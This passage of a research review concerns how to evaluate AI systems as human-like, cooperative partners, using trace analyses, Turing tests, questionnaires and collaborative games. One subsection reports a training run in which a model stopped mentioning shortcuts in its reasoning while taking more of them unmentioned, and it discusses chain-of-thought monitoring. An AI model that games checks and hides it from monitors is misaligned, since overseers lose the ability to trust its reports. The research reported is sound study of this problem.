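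| | Lost by gathering poor evidence | Lost by drawing poor conclusions | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points | 7.3 points |
| Models reasoning at length | 5.1 points | 2.9 points | 8.0 points |

The optimal player succeeds 67.8% of the time. People and models succeeded at nearly the same rate, around 60%, but for opposite reasons. A test that recorded only the final answer would have missed that difference.

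Eight models played with both brief and extended reasoning. Extended reasoning cut their losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average and from poor evidence by only 3.0. The one model whose output the researchers broke down, gpt-oss-20b, wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (word fragments) on choosing buttons and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final answer, yet the final answer improved more.

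With extended reasoning, the models usually gave early and late evidence more equal weight, were less likely to repeat their last choice, and acted more decisively on what they had learned. Guiomar and colleagues describe this as a shift towards human-like strategies, and their fitted measures support that description. But the models also drew better conclusions than people on average, so in that respect they did not resemble people.

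A partner often gathers evidence by asking a question or trying something to see how the other person reacts. A customer-service agent may reason without error from what the customer has said but never ask for the one detail that matters. The button game had no partner, so it can't show that models fail this way with people. It is still a reason to score a system's questions separately from its conclusions, however thorough the trace looks.

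### Losing a correct belief about an opponent

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 play 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each thirty rounds long and against one of five scripted opponents. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, one played tit-for-tat, and one cooperated until the model first defected and then always defected. The model did not know which opponent it was facing. In each round it saw the results of up to ten previous rounds and wrote a reasoning trace before it moved.

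To track the model's beliefs, the researchers cut off each trace after every sentence and had the model answer two multiple-choice questions, one about what kind of opponent it was facing and one about whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability of each answer.

Reasoning helped against most opponents. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the model's probability of making the most profitable move rose from 27% before the trace to 83% after it, but against tit-for-tat it fell from 71% to 35%. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended up wrong about its opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the trace. In one such round, it concluded at about the fiftieth sentence that the opponent was playing tit-for-tat, returned to an old defection in the record about seventeen sentences later, and soon dropped that conclusion and moved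 towards defecting.

That mistake lowers the model's expected score. According to the model's instructions, the game had a 70% chance of continuing after each round. Once both players are defecting, a model that keeps defecting against tit-for-tat can expect $1/(1-0.7)$, or about 3.3 points. If it switches to cooperation, it gets 0 in the current round and 3 in every later one, for an expected total of $0.7 \times 3/(1-0.7) = 7$. Against an opponent who always defects, switching only loses points. The best move therefore depends on which strategy the model attributes to its opponent.

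Some of these errors came from missing evidence rather than faulty reasoning. If all ten visible rounds show both sides defecting, tit-for-tat and constant defection look identical, and the model's own defections helped to produce that record. The model could tell the two strategies apart by cooperating once and watching the reply. The 94.6% figure also needs some caution, because the answers changed a good deal from sentence to sentence and the correct belief may have been brief in some traces.

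The traces also left out concepts that the model may have considered. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a technique that estimates, from the model's internal activity, which words it is inclined towards at each point. In 74% of rounds, words such as "exploit" were among the top twenty candidates at some point but never appeared in the trace. The figure was 71% for words about punishment and only 2% for words about reciprocity. With twenty candidates at every position in a long text, a word can turn up without influencing the decision, and the researchers did not test whether removing these concepts changed the moves. Still, an evaluator cannot rule out that exploitation played a part just because the trace doesn't mention it.

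These results all come from one fairly small model playing against opponents that follow fixed scripts. No people played, so the study measures how profitable the model's choices were, not how human-like they were.

### When the text improves and the behaviour does not

A trace can also become a worse guide to behaviour during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61% during the run, while features of solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

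Someone who only counted words in the traces would have reported a large improvement. Talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, which is evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the original run.

The same could happen with human-likeness. If a developer rewarded traces for considering the partner's point of view, the model might learn to write more sentences about Tom but keep sending him the same messages. Google's run did not test this, but it is reason enough not to train a model on a trace score and then use that score as evidence of success. There may also be less to read in future, because models increasingly solve problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) links this trend to better pretraining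 and some changes of architecture.

### What a trace is good for

Traces are still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that reading them can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone. Catching misbehaviour is easier than measuring human-likeness, because a single written plan to cheat is worth knowing about whether or not a person would have written it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma study, certain sentences in the traces also influenced the model's later predictions, which changed when those sentences were deleted.

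*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates several properties of a reasoning trace: whether a person can follow it (legibility), whether it covers all the reasoning the answer needed, whether it reflects the model's actual reasoning, and whether it matches the final response. An evaluator of partners can check the match directly. For example, if the trace contains a plan to ask Tom which figure he means, the evaluator can see whether the next message asks him.

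Traces are most useful after a collaboration has gone wrong. The model's moves against tit-for-tat show only that it defects too much. Its traces suggest that it mistook retaliation for hostility, which can be tested by telling the model that its partner copies its last move. The model should start cooperating if it had misread the partner, but the information should make little difference if it simply prefers to defect.

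The same approach works with human partners. Take the system whose trace contained "Tom has found this figure twice, so one word will do."

1. Turn the sentence into a prediction about a later turn. If the system is tracking what Tom knows, it should write a longer description for a newcomer who has never seen the figure. If it is only shortening with repetition, it should write "tray" again.
2. Write the prediction down, and test it in new games rather than the ones that suggested it.
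3. After round four, replace Tom with a newcomer in half of the games, chosen at random. Tell the system about the change, and let Tom carry on in the other half.
4. Compare the descriptions in round five without looking at the traces. Word counts are enough here. For something like a clarifying question, people or an automatic judge can label the messages.
5. Do the same with human-human pairs.

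The last step makes this a test of human-likeness by comparing the system with human directors. Let $\Delta_S$ be the average number of words the system writes for a newcomer minus the average it writes for Tom, and let $\Delta_H$ be the same difference for human directors. Suppose people average 2 words for Tom and 12 for the newcomer, while the system averages 2 and 3. Then $\Delta_H$ is 10 and $\Delta_S$ is 1, so the system has hardly adapted, even if its trace shows consideration for the newcomer. If the system instead averages 12 words for the newcomer, it has adapted about as much as people do, and the evaluator should give it credit for that even if its trace never mentions the change of partner.

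## Choosing what to ask the human partners

The test with the newcomer relies on word counts, and nobody asks Tom anything. But Tom has his own view of his partner, and an evaluator can ask for it in several ways:

- a guess: "Was your partner a person or an AI system?"
- a rating: "My partner took account of what I told them", from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree)
- a choice: "Which of these two partners would you like for the next game?"

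Evaluators can instead measure what both partners did, without asking them anything. These measures often give different results for the same system, so evaluators need to decide what they want to know before they write the questionnaire.

### Guessing which partner is human

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's test in close to its original form. Each interrogator had up to five minutes to talk to a person and a program side by side. The participants were 284 students and online workers, and the researchers analysed 1,023 games. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, but only 36% of the time when it had minimal instructions. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

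Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If they had been unable to tell it from a person, they would have picked it about half the time. So they were responding to some real difference, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it because GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than the actual people did.

A guess depends on what the guesser believes people and AI systems are like. One interrogator picked ELIZA as the human because the real person seemed too hostile. Another took a partner's mistake as a sign of humanity. Interrogators most often cited writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%), and cited knowledge or reasoning much less. Beliefs also vary between groups. Llama-3.1-405B, using the same persona, was picked as the human in 45% of its games with students and 65% of its games with online workers.

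These beliefs will change as people get used to new systems. *HAL* asked participants how they had decided which of two chatbots was more human-like, and 18 of the 55 who replied mentioned telltale signs of AI such as long dashes. A developer could make the system seem more human to those 18 people by removing the dashes, without changing what it is like as a partner.

The conversations were also short, with a median of eight messages. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) criticise this in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*. They also object that participants switched between the roles of interrogator and witness, took no quiz on the instructions and earned no bonus for a correct verdict. They argue that a machine scoring above 50% shows a flaw in the experiment, because a perfect imitation can only tie with the real thing. This doesn't follow, because interrogators with a mistaken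 idea of what people are like would produce the same result in a flawless experiment.

Rahimov and colleagues compared a simple and an enhanced version of the test. In the simple version, participants chatted for two minutes with one partner, which was always an AI system. In the enhanced version, they chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system side by side, and the participant and the person both earned a bonus if the participant correctly told them apart. An off-the-shelf model passed the simple test and failed the enhanced one. The extra three minutes may have helped participants detect the model, but so may the second partner, the bonus or the quiz, since all of these changed together. Jones and Bergen's test also lasted five minutes.

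A newer design has no interrogator. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* by Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), people and language models chat in rooms of four for three minutes, with no set topic. Nobody knows how many of the others are human. Afterwards every member of the room, models included, names the ones they think were people. This is closer to ordinary group chat, and it also measures how often people fail to recognise each other, which any evaluator using guesses ought to know. In a trial with 17 people and 19 agents running on small open models, the people correctly identified about 66% of the other humans.

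The trial's main result, an accuracy of 72% for human judges, is hard to interpret. Di Maio and colleagues say that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans and nobody else, which someone guessing at random would manage one time in eight. Elsewhere they describe the figure as accuracy in labelling individual participants, and a random guesser would score much higher on that measure. The models also sent about 3.5 times as many messages as people did, and their messages were more than three times as long, so a judge could have done well just by noticing how much each participant wrote.

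None of these tests gave the partners a task to do together. After a shared task, an evaluator can ask the system's partners whether they worked with a person or an AI system, how confident they are, and why they think so. The evaluator should ask the same of people who had a human partner. If 30% of those people say "AI system", a system that 35% of its partners identify as AI is close to the human level.

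### The traits behind the guesses

*HAL* turns such judgements into a list of traits. The researchers took 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games and had GPT-5 guess the human in each pair and give reasons. They condensed 2,735 reasons into 32 traits. GPT-5 then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on every trait, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to find the weights that best separated people from programs. They kept the 16 traits with the largest weights, positive or negative.

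| Raises the score | Weight | Lowers the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | 1.37 | Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |
| Small typos and loose punctuation | 0.71 | Niche cultural references | −0.50 |
| Lowercase texting style | 0.47 | Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Simple personal reasons for choices | 0.34 | Mentions of recent activity or surroundings | −0.36 |
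| Building on the other person's message | 0.31 | Playful humour | −0.31 |
| Impatience, or ending the chat quickly | 0.26 | Emojis and playful spellings | −0.25 |
| Admitting not knowing something | 0.12 | Slang and abbreviations | −0.22 |
| | | Direct answers about oneself | −0.19 |
| | | Staying on topic and steering the chat | −0.18 |

If $A_i$ is the rating on trait $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, the human-likeness score is

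$$\text{score} = -2.66 + \sum_{i=1}^{16} w_i A_i.$$

Going from 2 to 4 on brief, casual replies adds about 2.7 points, while the same increase on follow-up questions takes away about 0.9.

The right-hand side of the table looks odd because every trait on the list began as a reason for thinking that someone was human. But the weights come from one set of games, and many programs in those games had instructions to use slang and sound at home on the internet. They may well have overdone it, which would make slang a sign of a machine in that data. The researchers warn that the weights are not a universal measure of human-likeness. Still, the score separated human from AI patients in medical conversations that were not used to set the weights.

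For someone evaluating a partner, the list is more useful as a record of the traits that identify programs in casual chat. Only a few of the traits relate to working together, and one of those, asking natural follow-up questions, counts against the system. When the researchers trained a model to raise its score, the biggest change was that its replies became shorter and more casual. In side-by-side chats, people chose it as the more human-like somewhat more often than they chose the original model, but nobody tested whether it had become any better to work with.

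### Rating the partner and the team

Ratings make sense even when everyone knows that the partner is a machine. Psychologists have long studied how people judge each other's warmth (roughly, good intentions) and competence, and by 2022 researchers were collecting the same judgements about programs that play cooperative games. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists warmth, competence, intentionality and fun among the traits that earlier research had linked to successful collaboration. Warmth and competence describe the partner, and an evaluator may also want to ask how the cooperation itself went.

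*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* provides two questionnaires for human partners. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale is based on a theory of joint activity that lists eight qualities of a good teammate, such as making intentions clear, knowing one's own limits and responding to direction. The researchers rewrote these as 15 everyday statements that begin "I had the feeling that" and end with, for example, "the agent was able to incorporate information I shared" or "the agent was dependable". The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements. Three are about the team ("The agent and I were a team"), three about the partner ("The agent supported me") and three about the respondent's own part ("I supported the agent"). People rate each statement from 1 to 6. A second version of each scale replaces "the agent" with "the person" so that human-human pairs can fill it in too.

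The researchers tried the scales on 409 people in three studies. In the first, 94 students played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based program and a learned program. In the second, 182 people corrected factual errors in articles with four versions of a chatbot, which differed in how well they supported that goal. In the third, 133 drivers of electric cars rated a trip planner on the cooperativity scale only, because a trip planner isn't really a teammate.

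The researchers first checked whether answers to the different statements rise and fall together, as they should if the statements measure one thing. The usual index, Cronbach's alpha, is 1 when they do so perfectly, and it averaged 0.93 for cooperativity. The researchers dropped one statement, about whether the partner could tell that the two of them had different approaches, because it fitted badly and people felt unsure how to answer it. That left 14 statements. They then checked whether the scores separated partners who ought to differ, and expected the person to rank first and the learned program last.

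| Average rating in Hanabi (1 to 6) | Person | Rule-based program | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The order came out as expected except in the last row, where people rated their own contribution equally well whichever partner they had. This may be vanity, or it may be because Hanabi forces everyone to cooperate, which leaves little difference for people to report. Either way, an evaluator should give a separate score for each part of the teaming scale, because a combined score would hide some of the difference between a good partner and a bad one.

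A general liking for the partner could also have raised every score, since people filled in all the questionnaires in one sitting and cooperativity scores were closely related to ratings of competence (an average correlation of 0.74). The researchers have not yet shown that higher scores go with better results on the task. Some statements make no sense for some tasks. For example, Hanabi players share a single goal, so they could not sensibly say whether their partner had put its own goals aside. The researchers advise a small pilot in which people also rate how confident they are in each answer.

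Neither questionnaire measures human-likeness, since a tireless and perfectly clear machine could outscore a person on both. An evaluator who wants to know how human-like the partners found the system has to ask them directly, for example with the statement "My partner behaved as a person would have in this game".

### What a label does to the answers

The students did not know during the Hanabi games whether they were playing with a person or a program. The researchers told them just before the questionnaires. The comparison between the two programs is still fair, because the students were told that both were programs. But the person scored only 0.4 points higher than the rule-based program on cooperativity, and the study doesn't show how much of that lead came from the play and how much from the word "human".

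Labeling a partner as an AI may itself affect people's answers. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, cite earlier research in which disclosing that a partner was an AI system changed people's attitudes, expectations and trust. In their own experiments, which concern choices more than ratings, the label made people less likely to choose AI partners at first, even though they did not expect worse treatment from them.

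To measure how knowing what the partner is affects ratings, the evaluator can tell a randomly chosen half of the participants before they rate it and the other half afterwards. Ratings from participants told afterwards are closer to a judgement of behaviour alone, although some will have guessed. Ratings from those told beforehand are a better guide to what users will think of a system that announces itself as AI. If the two sets of ratings differ, the evaluator should report both.

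### Choosing whom to work with again

A person may rate two partners equally and still have a clear favourite, so evaluators also ask people to choose. Mayer and colleagues did this with a game in which a person and a program chase moving targets worth different numbers of points. Whoever reaches a target first removes it from the screen. The 287 people in the analysis each played with two of five programs, said which they preferred, and then did the same with a different number of targets.

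One program, called Ignorant, planned its own best route and ignored the target its partner was after. The other four avoided the partner's targets. One of them, Bottom-Feeder, went for the least valuable targets and left the good ones to the human. When targets were scarce, teams with Ignorant had the highest scores, but people picked Ignorant in only 20% of its match-ups, compared with 67% for Bottom-Feeder. They rated Ignorant as no less competent than two of the programs they liked better.

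To find out what drove the choices, the researchers gave each program a utility $U$, a number for how attractive it is, and assumed that

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choose } X)}{P(\text{choose } Y)} = U_X - U_Y.$$

For example, 82% of people preferred a program called Omit to Ignorant when targets were scarce, which puts Omit ahead by $\ln(0.82/0.18)$, or about 1.5. The next question was which features of the games could explain such gaps. Neither the person's score nor the program's made a noticeable difference, but people favoured programs whose score was close to their own. When targets were scarce, they also avoided programs that stole targets from them. Falling behind the program bothered them more than getting ahead of it.

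Measures taken from the game predicted 62% of choices correctly. The ratings predicted 84% when targets were scarce and 81% when they were plentiful. The ratings had an advantage because the people who gave them also made the choices, at about the same time. But an evaluator who looked only at team scores when targets were scarce would have picked the program that people least wanted to play with.

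The 2021 Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues had already found that people could dislike a learned teammate that didn't lower their score. Mayer and colleagues' programs differed in known ways, so it is easier to see what people objected to. Performance and preference can also go together. Omit, which avoided whatever its partner was chasing, was popular at both settings, and when targets were plentiful its teams scored at least as well as Ignorant's.

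All the partners in that game were programs. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, 975 people took part in groups where half of the available partners could be GPT-4o. They played a competitive version of the trust game. A selector had 10 points and could send the same question to two candidates. After reading the replies, the selector gave the points to one candidate or kept them. The chosen candidate received triple the points and could return any part of them.

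The bots were a much better choice than people. In the first study they returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 from people, and they kept their promises more reliably. Their messages were also more than twice as long, which in principle made them easy to spot. Yet while the bots' identity was hidden, selectors chose them 41% of the time and people 45%, which is no real difference. Selectors expected similar returns from both because they had mixed up their experiences, attributing some of the bots' generosity to people and some of the people's stinginess to bots.

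In the second study, some groups saw labels showing which candidates were bots and which were people. In the first two rounds, selectors in these groups chose bots 36% of the time and people 53%. By the second half of the ten-round game, they chose bots 54% of the time and people 39%, because they could now keep track of who returned what. In the second half of a third study, which ran for 18 rounds, selectors chose bots more often than people even without labels, by 50% to 41%.

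Tests of two, ten and eighteen rounds would therefore have produced different results for the same bots. Selectors also met new combinations of unnamed candidates each round, so they were learning about kinds of partner and could not build a relationship with one. In a study of repeated partnership, it would help to give each partner a stable, neutral identity, as Mayer and colleagues did by naming their programs after colours. People can then choose based on what each partner did, and the evaluator can add a "human" or "AI" label as a separate condition.

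### Measuring behaviour directly

In Jiang and colleagues' first study, the bots behaved very differently from the people, but an evaluator who relied on the selectors' choices would have judged them alike. The bots returned 7.7 points more on average, a gap larger than the typical spread among people, whose returns within a round had a standard deviation of about 6.5. The bots' returns also varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 3.4. A developer could match the human average by telling the bots to return less, but they would still lack the mix of generous and selfish individuals found in any group of people. A comparison with a human-human control should therefore cover the spread as well as the average.

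Measured behaviour doesn't depend on Tom's opinion of AI, but it does depend on what the evaluator chooses to count. Some things that are easy to count matter little to a partner. In the Turing Hotel trial, people made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the models. A system could match the human rate and still use forty words to describe the kneeling figure in every round.

The behaviours most worth counting are those that a partner has to adjust to. These include the length of each description in the picture-naming game, whether the system asks when a message in that game is unclear, and the number of stolen targets in Mayer and colleagues' game. The evaluator should choose which behaviours to count before seeing the results, because any system will look human on some measures if there are enough of them.

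The human partners' behaviour is also evidence. People may wait for the system, check its work or redo it, regardless of their questionnaire answers. The researchers who developed the cooperation scales suggest recording how often people override an AI system's suggestions and whether they say "we" when they describe the interaction. Task scores are also worth recording, but as a measure of team performance.

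### Whether a partner should be human-like

These measures disagree partly because researchers disagree about the goal. The argument for human-likeness is that people can predict a partner who acts as they would. The designers of the cooperation scales expected the rule-based Hanabi program to do better than the learned one, partly because its rules came from human play and so should be easier for people to predict. People did rate it as more predictable, giving it 3.7 out of 6 when asked whether they could predict how their partner would react. They gave a real person the same score and the learned program 2.3. In Mayer and colleagues' game, people also tended to choose the program whose playing style they rated as more like their own.

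Neither result separates human-likeness from other factors. The learned Hanabi program had trained with only one partner, and programs trained that way often make more mistakes with other partners. People may also say that a partner plays like them because they already like it.

Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) present the other side in *It Felt a Bit Eerie*. They built three versions of a writing assistant and recruited 48 people, 16 for each version. Each person wrote a short opinion piece with one version, then briefly tried the other two. The first version made suggestions only when the writer asked. The second made them unprompted as the person wrote. The third did the same but also had a visible cursor, which moved through the text as if reading and typed its suggestions letter by letter.

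In interviews, people said that the second and third versions felt more human, but many did not enjoy this. They felt watched or judged, and some stopped mid-sentence to see what the cursor would do. When asked whether human-likeness should be a goal, they generally said that they wanted to use this assistant as a tool, and that a tool didn't need to seem human.

The ratings were less clear-cut. On a questionnaire scale for human-likeness in communication, the version that worked only on request scored 19.5, the unprompted one 15.5 and the one with the cursor 20.0. People therefore rated the second version as less human than the first, although they had called it more human when they talked about it. Yin and colleagues suggest that its timing led people to expect human communication, which it didn't deliver. With 16 people per version, the differences are only borderline statistically significant.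 Overall, people rated the most human-like version about as highly as a partner as the most machine-like one.

Reactions to the cursor also support the argument from predictability. Several people liked seeing where the assistant was working, because they could carry on somewhere else. Part of the unease was about something human co-authors do too, as one participant said they also disliked people hovering over their text. An assistant that interrupts a writer mid-thought may be accurately imitating a human habit that nobody wanted it to imitate.

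The two sides are mostly talking about different behaviours. A shared name for the kneeling figure saves Tom work, but only if his partner sticks to it. A partner that types at human speed mainly makes him wait. Evaluators can learn more by testing such features one at a time than by asking whether people want a human-like partner in general. Whether a system should be human-like also depends on what it is for. A program that plays a patient so that doctors can practise difficult conversations has to be human-like, or they will practise the wrong thing. A system that deals with the public may need to avoid being taken for a person. For that system, a high score on Jones and Bergen's test could be a reason for concern, because, as they point out, the test also measures the ability to deceive.

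### Matching the measure to the purpose

| What the evaluator wants to know | Main measure | What to collect alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system behave as people do? | Measured behaviour, compared with human-human pairs in both average and spread | Ratings of human-likeness from people who have not seen a label |
| Could users mistake it for a person? | A guess, also put to people with human partners | Confidence, reasons, and who the judges were |
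| Does the team do well? | Task score, time and errors | How much work the human did to get there |
| Does it cooperate well, and what should the developer fix? | The Perceived Cooperativity Scale, read statement by statement | The same scale from human-human pairs |
| Do the two feel like a team? | The team and partner parts of the Teaming Perception Scale | Repeated ratings, one after each session |
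| Will people want to work with it again? | Choices between partners with stable names, repeated over many rounds | Choices with and without an "AI" label |
| Does a particular human-like feature help? | Task scores and ratings with and without the feature, assigned at random | Interviews, and signs of waiting or distraction |

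## Choosing the task and its length

If the target figure lit up on Tom's screen as well as on Mara's, he would click on the right one every time, whatever she wrote. An evaluator could still count the words in her messages or ask Tom to rate her, but would learn little about her as a partner, because Tom could do the task without one.

The task has to give each partner something the other lacks. Earlier turns also have to matter later, so that a partner who remembers and adapts has an advantage over one who starts afresh each time. The evaluator also needs a way to check whether the pair succeeded, so that the result doesn't rest only on opinions. The picture-naming game meets all three conditions because Tom can't see which figure is the target, the same figures keep coming back, and every click is right or wrong. Many tasks that look collaborative fail at least one condition, and an evaluator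 can often discover this in a small pilot.

### Whether the partners need each other

Overcooked teams can score well without working together. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) had people cook in two kitchens with four programs that had learned to play by earning points with many simulated partners. Neither cook can make soup alone in the divided kitchen, but either can in the open one, although passing onions across the counter is more efficient.

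To measure cooperation, the researchers counted how often one cook's action made the other's possible. Each action $a$ has preconditions, $\text{pre}(a)$, which must be true before a cook can take it, and effects, $\text{add}(a)$, which it makes true. An action by cook $j$ and a later action by cook $i$ are interdependent if

$$\text{add}(a_j) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i).$$

For example, when one cook puts an onion on the counter, "onion on counter" becomes true, and the other cook can pick the onion up only if that is true. The exchange is constructive if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the cooks didn't just hand it back and forth.

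Thirty-one people took part in the main study, after a pilot with five. The correlation between a team's constructive exchanges and its score was 0.81 in the divided kitchen but only 0.19 in the open kitchen. The same gap appeared when the programs played with copies of themselves. COLE and HSP, two of the programs, each scored 120 in the open kitchen, but COLE's teams averaged 10.2 constructive exchanges and HSP's averaged 1.8.

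A task that forces cooperation, as the divided kitchen does, can hide how a program behaves when it has a choice. The programs ignored between 37% and 41% of people's attempts to cooperate in the divided kitchen, and between 70% and 98% in the open one. An evaluator who wants the score to reflect cooperation should use a task that neither partner can do alone. To test whether a system takes up offers of help, the evaluator needs a task the system could do alone, and has to count the offers as well as the points.

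These counts treat any onion left on the counter as an offer, even if the person only wanted free hands. A program that fetches its own onion may do so because it is quicker. The counts also miss cooperation that involves no object, such as staying out of someone's way. Biswas and colleagues had no human-human control, so their figures don't show how many offers a person would have ignored.

### Whether replies change anything

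Partners can need each other's information without needing a conversation. If Mara knows a door code and Tom is standing at the door, she can send him the code in one message. *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference in levels. At level 0, a player can solve the task alone. At level 1, one message of limited length from the partner is enough. At level 2, the partner has to hear something before knowing what to send. For example, if Mara must decide whether her picture contains more beads than Tom's, she asks how many he has and he replies "three". Higher levels need longer exchanges. A test of partnership should use tasks at level 2 or above.

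A task's level depends partly on how clever the players are. In one of the researchers' games, each player sees a position from the same chess game, and the two must work out which came earlier. Pieces only ever leave the board, so a player can usually tell the partner enough by reporting how many are left and how far the pawns have advanced. The task is therefore close to level 1 for a player who thinks of counting the pieces, even though it seems to call for a long discussion. Of the models tested in the main comparison, only Gemini 2.5 Pro thought of this.

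The researchers also tested whether players benefit from taking turns. They gave each player 128 tokens to divide over a conversation of 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns, so each player sends between one long message and eight short ones. Extra turns should never hurt, because players could always cut a long message into pieces and ignore the replies. If players use the replies, extra turns should help.

More turns didn't improve accuracy for most models and games. On questions about a pair of photographs, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning got 61.5% right with two turns and 58.8% with 16. In a task that involved picking out a picture from a description, every model did worse when allowed more turns, largely because the models answered early. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average when allowed 16. Newer Gemini models showed similar trends.

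In one game, two players try to find the one person who appears in both their databases. The models' accuracy rose with the number of turns, but so did the accuracy of a program that proposed a random person each time. With 16 turns, that program beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. The models were mostly guessing too, and more turns gave them more guesses. Improvement over turns is therefore weak evidence of collaboration until the evaluator compares it with what guessing would achieve.

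A flat result is also ambiguous, because the players may be wasting their turns or the task may not need them. Testing human pairs can help show which is true. Eisenstein and colleagues compared their models with earlier recordings of people doing a similar picture task. The people succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, using about 60 words per picture between them. The comparison is rough, because the people were speaking, had no word limit and chose among more pictures. An evaluator can get a clearer answer by having some human pairs do the task with a single message each way and others with free conversation. If conversation doesn't help people, the task can reveal little about a system's skill at conversation.

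Checking whether history matters is just as easy. In the picture-naming game, the evaluator can show Mara's messages from round four to people who never saw rounds one to three. If they find the figure as often as Tom does, the earlier rounds didn't help him. In a game with payoffs, the evaluator can give some players a new partner every round and let others keep the same one. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses as a benchmark an earlier 100-round game played by people, who cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when partners kept changing.

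### Fifty rounds of naming pictures

In the picture-naming study by Jones and colleagues, each pair saw ten figures and played 50 rounds in five blocks of ten, with each figure serving as the target once per block. The partners swapped roles after each round. The 109 students in the first experiment did not know whether their partner was a person or GPT-5. The researchers also ran games between two copies of GPT-5.

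Because the roles alternate, the evaluator can see whether a player adopts a name its partner came up with. If Mara has called a figure "tray man" and the system later has to describe that figure, it can use her name or ignore it. In a game where Mara always directs, the system never has this choice.

The researchers measured accuracy, the number of words in each description, and how far its wording overlapped with the pair's previous description of the same figure. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of different words in the two descriptions, the overlap is

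$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of words they share divided by the number of words that appear in either. Mara's "kneeling man with the tray" and "tray man" share two words out of five, so their overlap is 0.4.

That is a modest score for a name Tom would easily recognise. One weakness of the measure is that dropping words lowers the overlap even when all the remaining words come from the old description. A system that writes 50 different words each time and changes only two of them scores 48/52, or 0.92. Evaluators should consider overlap together with length. They could also record what share of the words in the new description appeared in the old one, which is 100% for "tray man".

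| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | A person and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first block | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Accuracy by the end | 93% | 99% | about 70% |
| Words per description by the end | 6 | 56 | about 30 |
| Overlap with the previous description by the end | 0.43 | about twice as high as for two people | 0.3 |
| Descriptions based mainly on a likeness ("the ice skater") | 68% | 5% | 24% |

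An evaluator who stopped after one block would have thought that GPT-5 did about equally badly with a copy of itself and with a person. By the second block, the GPT-5 pairs had jumped to 86%, while the mixed pairs were improving only slowly. GPT-5 could clearly settle on descriptions that worked, but it did so only with its copy.

The GPT-5 pairs ended up more accurate than the human pairs, but they wrote about nine times as many words, mostly about triangles and angles.

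Some of the trouble in the mixed pairs came from what GPT-5 did after a success. In the other kinds of pair, including GPT-5 with its copy, players stuck more closely to a description if it had worked the last time. GPT-5 showed no detectable tendency to do this when it was describing figures to a person. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people. Since both players shape a mixed pair's messages, the evaluator should report the person's and the system's separately.

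### Making the system sound human

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether GPT-5's style was to blame. Some people played with a version told to describe figures by what they resembled, to be very brief and to get briefer as the game went on. The researchers had adjusted these instructions in games between copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions looked human. They analysed 39 games with this version, 39 with the original and 32 between people.

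Fifty-nine percent of partners took this version for a person, compared with 12% for the original version and 84% for real people. With only 39 games, the true rate for the new version could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 74%. Descriptions in these pairs were as short as in human pairs, and people rated the new version more helpful and adaptable than the original. Accuracy also improved, but both accuracy and the overlap between descriptions stayed well below the levels in human pairs.

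This shows that long messages were not the only thing holding the mixed pairs back. GPT-5 can also form short conventions, since pairs of copies with the new instructions were brief, consistent and highly accurate. But their brevity is weak evidence that they were adapting to each other. GPT-5 was instructed to shorten its descriptions, so it might have done so even with a partner who couldn't follow them. An evaluator should not count a behaviour as evidence of human-likeness if the system was prompted to produce it.

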